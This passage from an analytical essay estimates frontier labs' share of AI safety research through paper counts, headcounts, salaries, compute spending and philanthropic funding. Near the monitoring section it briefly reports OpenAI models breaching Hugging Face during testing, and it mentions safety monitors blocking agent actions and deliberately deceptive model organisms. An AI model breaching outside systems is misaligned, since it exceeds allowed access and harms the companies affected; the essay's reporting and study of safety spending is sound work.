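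Their review covers only the labs, so it can't show which areas the labs dominated. Comparing it with the conference papers gives a rough idea, although the years differ and the categories match only loosely.

| Research area | Share of 80 lab papers, 2022–2024 | Share of 2,328 conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (conferences: alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
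| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness (conferences: including red-teaming) | 13% | 25% |
| Safety evaluations (conferences: dangerous capabilities only) | 11% | 2% |
| Honesty (conferences: scheming and deception) | 4% | 1% |
| Power-seeking | 4% | no category |
| Safety by design (conferences: agent foundations) | 3% | 1% |
| Unlearning | 3% | no category |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
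| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Enhancing human feedback means finding better ways to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, including answers too hard for people to judge unaided. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise bad to study them. Control means trying to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer.

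Of the labs' 80 papers, 69 fall in the top four rows. The labs differ most from the conferences on evaluation, though part of the difference must come from the narrower conference category. Interpretability got about the same attention from both. Delaney and colleagues wondered whether it ranked high among the labs more because of Anthropic's history and values than any commercial motive, since Anthropic had written 12 of the papers.

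For the rest, they looked at whether an approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to offend anyone or give advice on committing crimes, and much better at doing what the user wants. Evaluations help a company reassure regulators, and a company that designs its own can shape them to suit itself.

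A company that publishes a model organism, such as a deceptive model, may alarm the public, invite new rules and, if something later goes wrong, make it easier for a court to find that the company knew of the danger. No company has much reason to pay for preventing accidents between several companies' AI agents, because nobody is sure whom to blame for them.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (building systems on fundamentally safer principles) to remain neglected unless governments or philanthropists paid for them. They thought the labs would do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. These forecasts are hard to check with conference papers because the three-conference dataset, which covers more than seven years, has only nine papers on control and five on model organisms from labs or anyone else.

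A count of zero does not necessarily mean that a lab published nothing on a topic. Google DeepMind had published a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the review's search terms and first-author rule excluded it. The review's first version also left out relevant papers because of errors in its code.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an update and reuses part of the review's data. It covers January 2020 to March 2025, adds Meta and Microsoft, and compares the five companies with six American universities. Its definition of safety and reliability is wider than the review's and includes bias and the behaviour of products already in use. The companies had 383 of the 1,178 papers, or 33%. With credit split by author, they had the equivalent of 255 papers out of 693, or 37%.

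The 37% is the companies' share of what eleven institutions produced. It is far too high as an estimate for the field because the total leaves out every other university, nonprofit and government institute. Splitting the credit raised the companies' share because they kept 67% of the credit for their papers, while the universities kept 55%. The rest went mostly to co-authors elsewhere, who are not counted.

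Strauss and colleagues also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. This is some evidence that lab papers matter more on average, though a famous company's papers would attract attention anyway. The companies had increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and had largely left research on bias to the universities.

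### Safety within a lab's own output

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) estimated how much of each lab's own work is about safety, as Olson did, but he looked at publications instead of staff. He gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model judge from the titles alone whether each was about safety. Safety's share of the output fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

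The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company might simply have started to say more about its products. A commenter on his analysis said instead that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the search had missed. Finke agreed that he would need to add them.

Another commenter objected that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but are often willing to publish safety work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. Better searching can't fix either problem.

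Publishing a larger share of safety work than of capability work could greatly exaggerate how much of a lab's research is on safety. If a lab had 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and published half of its safety projects and a twentieth of its capability projects, outsiders would see 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. They would conclude that 53% of the lab's research is on safety, when the true figure is 10%. Unpublished safety research also distorts the labs' apparent share of the world's safety research, but unpublished capability research doesn't, because that share counts only safety research.

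### Safety research that never reaches a conference

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a lab might keep safety research to itself. A paper on defending a model against attack may help the attackers. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them helps competitors. Or the researchers may not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a decline in publishing. Google DeepMind's published research on generative AI fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, though several universities' output fell too.

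The three-conference dataset leaves out much of what the labs publish, including preprints that never got into a conference, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts. It probably undercounts Anthropic the most. Anthropic has the fewest conference papers of the three labs, but a 2025 review by Arb Research that includes blog posts lists 21 selected outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. The review doesn't count every output, but Anthropic's move from last to first is what one would expect if it relied more on its own website than the other two labs do.

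Companies seem to have been moving away from conferences in other parts of AI too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that the proportion of papers acknowledging industry funding at ten leading AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. It suggested that large companies might be turning to their own channels, where they could get plenty of attention.

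People outside the labs also skip conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research also have no students who need publications to graduate. Conference counts probably understate the nonprofits' work too, relative to that of universities.

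So the bias against the labs has to be measured relative to everyone else. The dataset has 232 papers from the labs and 2,068 from elsewhere. If the labs produce half as many conference papers as outsiders from the same amount of research, doubling their count gives a corrected share of 18% (464 / 2,532). If they produce a third as many, the corrected share is 25% (696 / 2,764). A gap that large is believable for Anthropic but less so for Google DeepMind, which has more papers in the dataset than either of the other two labs. The gap would have to average that size across all three labs for their share of this wide field to reach a quarter.

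## What labs spend on staff and compute

Neither headcounts nor paper counts show what the research costs. Most of what a lab spends on safety research goes on people and computing power, and estimators usually start with the people:

staff cost = safety researchers × median salary × overhead multiplier

The multiplier turns a salary into a loaded cost. With a multiplier of 2, twenty researchers on $300,000 cost 20 × $300,000 × 2 = $12 million a year. The formula should use the mean salary. Using the median gives too low a figure for a company that pays a few people far more than everyone else, because their pay raises the wage bill without moving the median.

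### McAleese's staff model from 2023

McAleese applied the formula to four companies in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in 2023, two years before his count of the field. One of the four companies, Conjecture, is a safety start-up rather than a frontier lab.

| Company | Safety researchers | Median salary | Cost per researcher | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
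| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |
| All four | | | | $32 million |

Multiplying the midpoint of each team's size range by the cost per researcher gives $5 million for DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture. The total is $30.5 million, close to McAleese's $32 million. The table mistakenly gives twice Anthropic's median salary as $600,000 instead of $720,000. Correcting this adds $3 million to the midpoint total.

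McAleese estimated the total at $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the lowest and highest figures in the table gives a much wider range, $12 million to $73 million. His range is narrower because he used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that repeatedly draws a random value from each company's range and adds them up, and the four values are seldom all low or all high. This method is reasonable if the errors in the four estimates are independent. But McAleese estimated the size of all four teams from outside the companies, so if he overlooked part-time researchers at one, he probably overlooked them at the others. The wider range therefore seems more realistic.

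The multiplier of 2 is a rule of thumb. McAleese put payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions at about 30% of salary, and then allowed for office space, travel, events and compute. He also looked at the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its mathematical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. MIRI's ratio would lower the four companies' total to $26 million, and Redwood's would raise it to $53 million.

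Some of Redwood's extra spending presumably went on compute, so an estimate that adds a lab's compute separately should use a multiplier nearer to 1.6 to avoid counting some of it twice. The multiplier should also be lower for very highly paid researchers, because office costs for someone paid $1 million aren't five times those for someone paid $200,000.

McAleese estimated what the same teams would cost at nonprofits like Redwood or MIRI. He thought his estimate was probably too low, because he imagined a company like OpenAI would spend much more on compute than a nonprofit.

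### The same model with 2026 teams

The re-estimated teams for 2026, under the narrow definition, are 56 to 94 people at Google DeepMind, 16 to 30 at OpenAI and 40 to 80 at Anthropic. At McAleese's 2023 costs per researcher, they come to

Google DeepMind: 56–94 × $400,000 = $22–38 million

OpenAI: 16–30 × $600,000 = $10–18 million

Anthropic: 40–80 × $600,000 = $24–48 million

The total is $56 million to $104 million, or two to four times the 2023 midpoint for these three labs. All of that increase comes from larger teams.

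Pay has risen too, but it is hard to tell by how much for a typical safety researcher. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers "enormous compensation packages" to join Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Rivals had to respond to such offers, but the offers are weak evidence of median pay. Labs also pay staff partly in shares, whose cost depends on the date used to value them.

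The table below therefore uses three levels of loaded cost instead of a single salary. The lowest is about what McAleese assumed in 2023. The other two are assumptions, and the $2 million level represents a lab where typical pay, including shares, is well over $1 million.

| Safety researchers | $0.5 million each | $1 million each | $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (low narrow count, three labs) | $56 million | $112 million | $224 million |
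| 204 (high narrow count, three labs) | $102 million | $204 million | $408 million |
| 373 (Olson's count, four labs) | $187 million | $373 million | $746 million |

Uncertainty about pay and uncertainty about headcount can each change the total by a factor of three or four. For the narrow field, most of the plausible combinations of pay and headcount give a total between $100 million and $400 million a year.

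### Why compute now outweighs salaries

Computing makes up the vast majority of costs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*. OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models up to 2028.

Anthropic's compute spending has also grown much faster than any research team could. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That quarterly figure is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, about 92 times the 2023 total.

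Safety researchers use some of this compute when they train a model to misbehave and then try to correct it, record a large model's internal activity over millions of documents, or run an agent through the same test hundreds of times. If half of Anthropic's compute in 2023 went to R&D, and 6% of that half to safety, safety compute would have cost $13 million, close to the $15 million midpoint for staff in McAleese's model. At the same percentages, it would now cost $1.2 billion a year. Even 80 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost only $80 million.

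An estimate that excluded compute would have missed about half of Anthropic's safety spending in 2023. It would now miss more than 90%, if the 6% figure is roughly right.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

The 6% comes from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The paper proposes that labs report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers.

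Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety research from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The R&D total excludes compute for serving customers, so safety research's share of all the company's compute was lower.

Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it excluded safety work that also made models more capable, as well as the separate compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which check for misuse. The first exclusion could be large, because training on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' review of lab papers, makes a model both safer and more useful. If such dual-purpose work took another 6% of R&D compute and an estimator credited half of it to safety, the share would rise from 6% to 9%.

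Using a single week also adds uncertainty, because labs train their largest models in bursts. If one big run took half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, and the company used those chips to serve customers once the run ended, the same safety projects would then account for 12% of R&D compute. If no big run was under way, 6% could be higher than usual.

Anthropic gave another figure of about 12%, for safety's share of the compute behind R&D work that AI itself carries out. That work can't have taken more than half of all R&D compute, or safety's overall share would have been above 6%. If it took a fifth, safety got 12% of that fifth and only 4.5% of the rest:

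0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 6%

Safety researchers at Anthropic apparently use a larger share of their compute on agents, and a smaller share on training, than their colleagues do. This fits Anthropic's statement, which 凤凰网 also reports, that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic said that a share of compute is therefore not a direct measure of safety effort.

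The caveat is reasonable if effort means people's time and ideas, since an interpretability researcher may spend months on a small model and might not benefit from ten times as many chips. But it doesn't affect the spending share, which measures money whether or not it was well spent. The 6% is higher than Olson's 3.4% of employees, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's safety researchers have more compute than other staff, because Olson's percentage covers four companies and includes their sales staff and lawyers in the total.

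### Converting the percentage to dollars

The calculation has three parts:

safety compute = compute spending × R&D fraction × safety's share of R&D

With $10 billion of spending in the third quarter, half of it on R&D, this gives

$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $300 million a quarter

The table uses a range of values for the R&D fraction and for safety's share. The 3% column allows for the possibility that the week in July was unusual, and the 10% column counts some dual-purpose work as safety.

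| R&D fraction | Safety 3% of R&D | Safety 6% of R&D | Safety 10% of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $105 million | $210 million | $350 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| 65% | $195 million | $390 million | $650 million |

Reports about 2025 suggest that Anthropic's R&D fraction was at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's training spending at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI also found from press reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, or about $6.5 billion. Training therefore took about 63% of Anthropic's compute bill. The R&D fraction was higher if the $4.1 billion left out smaller experiments.

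But Anthropic has far more customers now. In 2025 it spent $2.4 billion on compute for uses other than training, which supported about $4.5 billion of revenue, or 53 cents of compute for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, has newer figures to check that ratio against. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

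At 53 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have taken $8.7 billion of the $8.945 billion spent on compute. That would leave almost nothing for research, yet the company kept training new models, so the cost of serving must have fallen relative to revenue. If it halved to 27 cents, serving took $4.3 billion and R&D got 51% of the compute. If it fell by only a third, R&D got 35%. Half is a decent guess for R&D's share of compute in 2026, but a third would not be surprising.

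The prospectus also supports earlier reporting on Anthropic's total compute spending. Epoch AI cited a report that this spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and the sum is almost exactly the prospectus's total for the half-year. On the same assumptions of 50% and 6%, safety compute cost about $268 million in those six months, less than in the third quarter alone.

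These dollar figures are based on the assumption that an hour costs the same on every chip. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for the data-centre capacity it rents from xAI. If it is, and it uses most of that capacity to serve customers, R&D accounts for a smaller share of compute spending than of chip-hours, and the $300 million estimate is too high.

The compute figure also doesn't match the headcount. $1.2 billion a year spread over 40 to 80 researchers is $15 million to $30 million each. A few teams may use that much, but it seems high for an average. More likely, Anthropic's definition of safety research covers many people whom McAleese's test leaves out. If 300 people shared the compute, each would use $4 million a year. Adding this compute to the salaries of the smaller group therefore probably mixes two definitions, but salaries are so much smaller than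 compute that the total barely changes.

Doubling the safety compute would take another $300 million a quarter from the compute used for capability research or for serving customers. Gan (2026) built an economic model of that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, subject to a limit on the services customers lose and a deadline for each new capability.

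Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives. It also leaves the world exposed to risk for longer at each level of capability and delays the better services customers would eventually get. If those later services are valuable enough, taking compute from customers sacrifices less value. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, moving customers' compute to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on how quickly extra compute makes AI safer, which is very uncertain, but they suggest that a lab could spend much more on safety without slowing its capability research if it served fewer customers.

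### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, a far larger share than 6%, to a new superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their Superalignment team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute.

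Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the amount would be a small share of its compute today, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power. Two years later it had about 1.7 million. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. The pledge would be larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received, which the announcement left unclear.

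A lab that wants to commit itself for several years therefore has to promise a share of its future compute, which is much more expensive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to R&D, each percentage point of R&D compute set aside for safety costs $250 million a year.

### Whether monitoring counts as research

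In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

The 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work takes a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion, monitoring costs $1 billion a year. If it takes a hundredth, monitoring costs $100 million. Either figure is well above the cost of 30 safety researchers, even at $2 million each, so monitoring could make up most of the estimate for OpenAI if it is included.

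Designing a monitor and measuring how often it misses something are both research. Running the finished monitor on every job is closer to a security expense, because it protects the company and perhaps the public but usually produces no new knowledge.

The best argument for counting some of the compute spent on monitoring as safety research is that monitors produce evidence researchers need. At Anthropic, a real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in every 47,000, according to 凤凰网. Other monitors go through finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. Those 50 may well teach researchers something about how agents misbehave. The compute spent on the rest is an operating cost, and an estimate that includes it should also include what banks and software companies spend on monitoring their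 own AI agents.

That month, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin attributes both decisions to a breach of the code-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI models during testing, and to strong results from the unreleased Astra model. OpenAI used the two weeks to make its research systems more secure and attack them to find weaknesses. The delay may have cost more than any of its safety experiments, but it would hardly show up in a measure of safety compute.

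### What other labs have disclosed

For Google DeepMind, even total compute is uncertain. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that use Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts DeepMind's compute at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 0.6 to 1.5 times OpenAI's.

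OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Outsiders also know a good deal about xAI's data centres in Memphis. Meta's frontier AI compute is harder to estimate because its advertising and Instagram feeds also use many chips. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about equally between frontier AI and these recommendation systems.

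None of these figures shows how much goes to safety, so one can only calculate what various shares would cost. If R&D took half of the $50 billion and OpenAI gave 3% of its R&D compute to safety, it would spend $750 million a year on that compute. With the same percentages and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's size relative to OpenAI, DeepMind would spend between $440 million and $1.1 billion. Its real cost would probably be lower, since Google owns most of its chips while OpenAI rents them. At 1%, either lab's figure would be two thirds lower.

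With Anthropic's $1.2 billion included, the three labs' total is $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion a year if OpenAI and DeepMind are both at 3%, and $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion if both are at 1%. Only Anthropic's figure is based on a disclosed percentage. Even so, staff costs of $100 million to $400 million are probably a small part of any total that includes compute.

### When AI agents do the research

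Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort because agents now do part of the work. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

To get these numbers, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a scale, designed by Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The 26% figure needs outside checking because Claude was both the subject of the study and the judge. The rise since February is probably too large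 to be only rating error.

Suppose agents lead 26% of the work on a safety team of 60, and the people spend all their time on the remaining 74%. The team then does as much work as about 81 people would without agents (60 / 0.74), but its headcount is still 60. This estimate is rough because people also supervise the agents, and the two kinds of work may not be equally valuable.

The effect of agents on the labs' share depends on whether outside researchers use them as much. The narrow estimate of 117 to 209 lab researchers has a midpoint of 163, which is 24% of the field if 514 people work outside the labs. Dividing 163 by 0.74 to adjust for agents raises the labs' share to 30%, but the share stays at 24% if outsiders get the same boost.

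Outsiders can rent the same AI agents that labs use, so the main difference is how many each can afford. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The copies closed 97% of the gap between a starting level of performance and a target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

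At $1 million a year each, those two researchers cost about $38,000 for the week, so the agents made much more progress for about half the money. The problem suited the agents because it had a score they could try to raise. Many safety questions have no such score, including whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Where agents can do the work, an outside group with $1 million could pay for about 55 projects of this size, while Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute in one quarter would pay for more than 16,000.

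In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If AI also comes to do more of the safety research, compute will become a better measure of how much of that research a lab does, and headcount a worse one.

### Proposals for audited figures

Anthropic called its measurements prototypes and said that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check such figures. Anthropic considers compute well suited to checking because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

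*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that every frontier lab regularly report how it divides its compute among AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland's main purpose is to make it possible to slow AI development, since a limit on R&D compute is of little use if nobody can tell how much a lab uses. The reported figures would also replace the two weakest numbers in the dollar calculation, the R&D fraction and safety's share of it.

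*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a lab might track and report its use of compute. The lab would log each job with its owner, the type of chip, the time it ran and the data or model it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how many chips were idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An auditor would verify the result.

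Their example of a disclosure, with invented numbers, gives 64% of all compute to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D and another 4% to safeguard classifiers. The other R&D is 6% of the R&D total, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. Adding the classifiers to both parts of the fraction raises it to 11%:

(4 + 4) / (64 + 4 + 4) = 11%

Listing the classifiers separately lets readers make that choice for themselves.

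The hardest part is deciding which jobs count as capability research. Dean and Larsen would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also preferred to include too much rather than too little. They noted that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but rejected it partly because they wanted companies to be free to use their remaining compute on safety.

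A strict rule suits a limit on capability research, because a loose one would let a lab carry on by relabelling its projects. But it makes the numerator too small when used to measure the labs' share of safety research. Much of the research on human feedback and interpretability at universities and nonprofits could also make models more capable, and nobody proposes to remove it from their totals. To compare the two fairly, an estimator would have to apply the strict rule to outside research too, or add the labs' dual-purpose work back in.

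## What is spent outside the labs, and the resulting share

The spending share also depends on what everyone else spends. This is easier to look up than the labs' spending, because many foundations publish their grants and governments publish their budgets. But foundations mostly report what they have promised, and a grant announced in 2026 may pay for research in 2028.

### Philanthropy

The best starting point is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's funders from Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public. These are its figures as of November 1, in millions of dollars.

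| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | not listed | 100 |
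| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds, long financed by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund for individuals and new groups | not listed | 10 |
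| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. An error in its entry would therefore matter more than errors in most of the other rows combined.

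Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure for 2025: $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them), up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). The second fund may include grants unrelated to AI, but the public lists leave out some large AI grants, and the $351 million doesn't appear to include policy work.

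Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 across the same areas as the $351 million. Its public lists showed only $287 million by mid-October, but they omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The $1 billion is believable because Coefficient often adds grants to the lists late and committed $352 million in August alone.

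That figure would have been hard to predict at the start of the year. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might focus on starting new groups that could absorb more money later. By September, its AI giving was on course to nearly triple.

The other large entries for 2026 are less certain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. According to a job posting, Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027, so it may pay out less in 2026.

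### Correcting for double counting and delay

Some of the money in the table appears twice because one funder gives it to another. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and put most of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. AISTOF made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund.

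McAleese had the same problem in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so he subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund before adding the two funders' totals. A similar correction here removes BlueDot's $11 million, about $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and about $3 million from Manifund, which together make about $17 million, or 1% of the total. This is probably slightly too much, because BlueDot has other donors too. Manifund is right that this kind of overlap barely affects the overall picture.

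The table may also contain overlap that is harder to see. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants and promised about $5 million to Lightcone's first round. If Coefficient counts those payments towards its $1 billion, they are in the table twice. Longview mostly recommends grants to donors instead of spending its own money, and Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than its main funder in 2025. A gift that both organisations advised on could appear in both totals.

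One way to catch such overlaps is to count the money by recipient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that one research nonprofit received in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Adding up what every research group received would count each dollar once, even if it had passed through several funds, as long as the total excluded groups that pass the money on.

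Manifund's grants database makes spending outside the labs easier to estimate. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 4,500 grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August, and $3.5 billion by November. But according to Manifund's *Trace* (2026), AI assigned most of the labels for each grant's purpose, and the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. The database has individual records for only 9% of the money it attributes to AISTOF.

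Multi-year grants distort the total far more than regranting does. Redwood's $70 million is for two years and Epoch AI's latest $68 million is for three, but Coefficient counts both in full in the year it commits the money. If giving were the same every year, spending from old grants would make up for the unspent part of new ones, but when giving nearly triples in a year, spending lags well behind.

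Coefficient's commitments were $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. If every grant lasts two years and half is spent in the year of the award, its grantees spend

(351 + 1,000) / 2 = $676 million

in 2026. With three-year grants, and 2024's $168 million included, they spend

(168 + 351 + 1,000) / 3 = $506 million

The two-year figure is a reasonable middle value, since many small grants last a year or less and some of the largest last longer.

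Actual grants may also differ from expected ones. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November. Lightcone's first round was supposed to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and is now expected to distribute about $45 million. SFF lowered the total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it. The largest uncertain amounts are from Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Replacing their targets with firmer figures (the $60 million and $30 million that Longview and Macroscopic gave in 2025, and the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August) removes $250 million from the total. Those figures may well be too low, because all three funders seem to be growing.

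Finally, some of the money goes to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 organisations that SFF had recommended for funding. Those that clearly worked on AI received $28.2 million, and the figure rises to $30.6 million if every organisation that did at least some AI work is included. The average of the two, $29.4 million, is 86% of SFF's total. Most of the rest went to biosecurity and various smaller causes. If the proportion is the same in 2026, about $9 million of SFF's $64 million is for causes other than AI.

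| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures for 2026 | | $1,852 million |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | −$250 million | $1,602 million |
| Remove grants between funders | −$17 million | $1,585 million |
| Spread Coefficient's grants over two years | −$324 million | $1,261 million |
| Use firmer figures for three funders | −$250 million | $1,011 million |
| Remove SFF's other causes | −$9 million | $1,002 million |

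The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and its wealth comes from a lab. Excluding the foundation, philanthropists are paying for roughly $1 billion of work in 2026, a little over half of the listed total.

### How much of this is research

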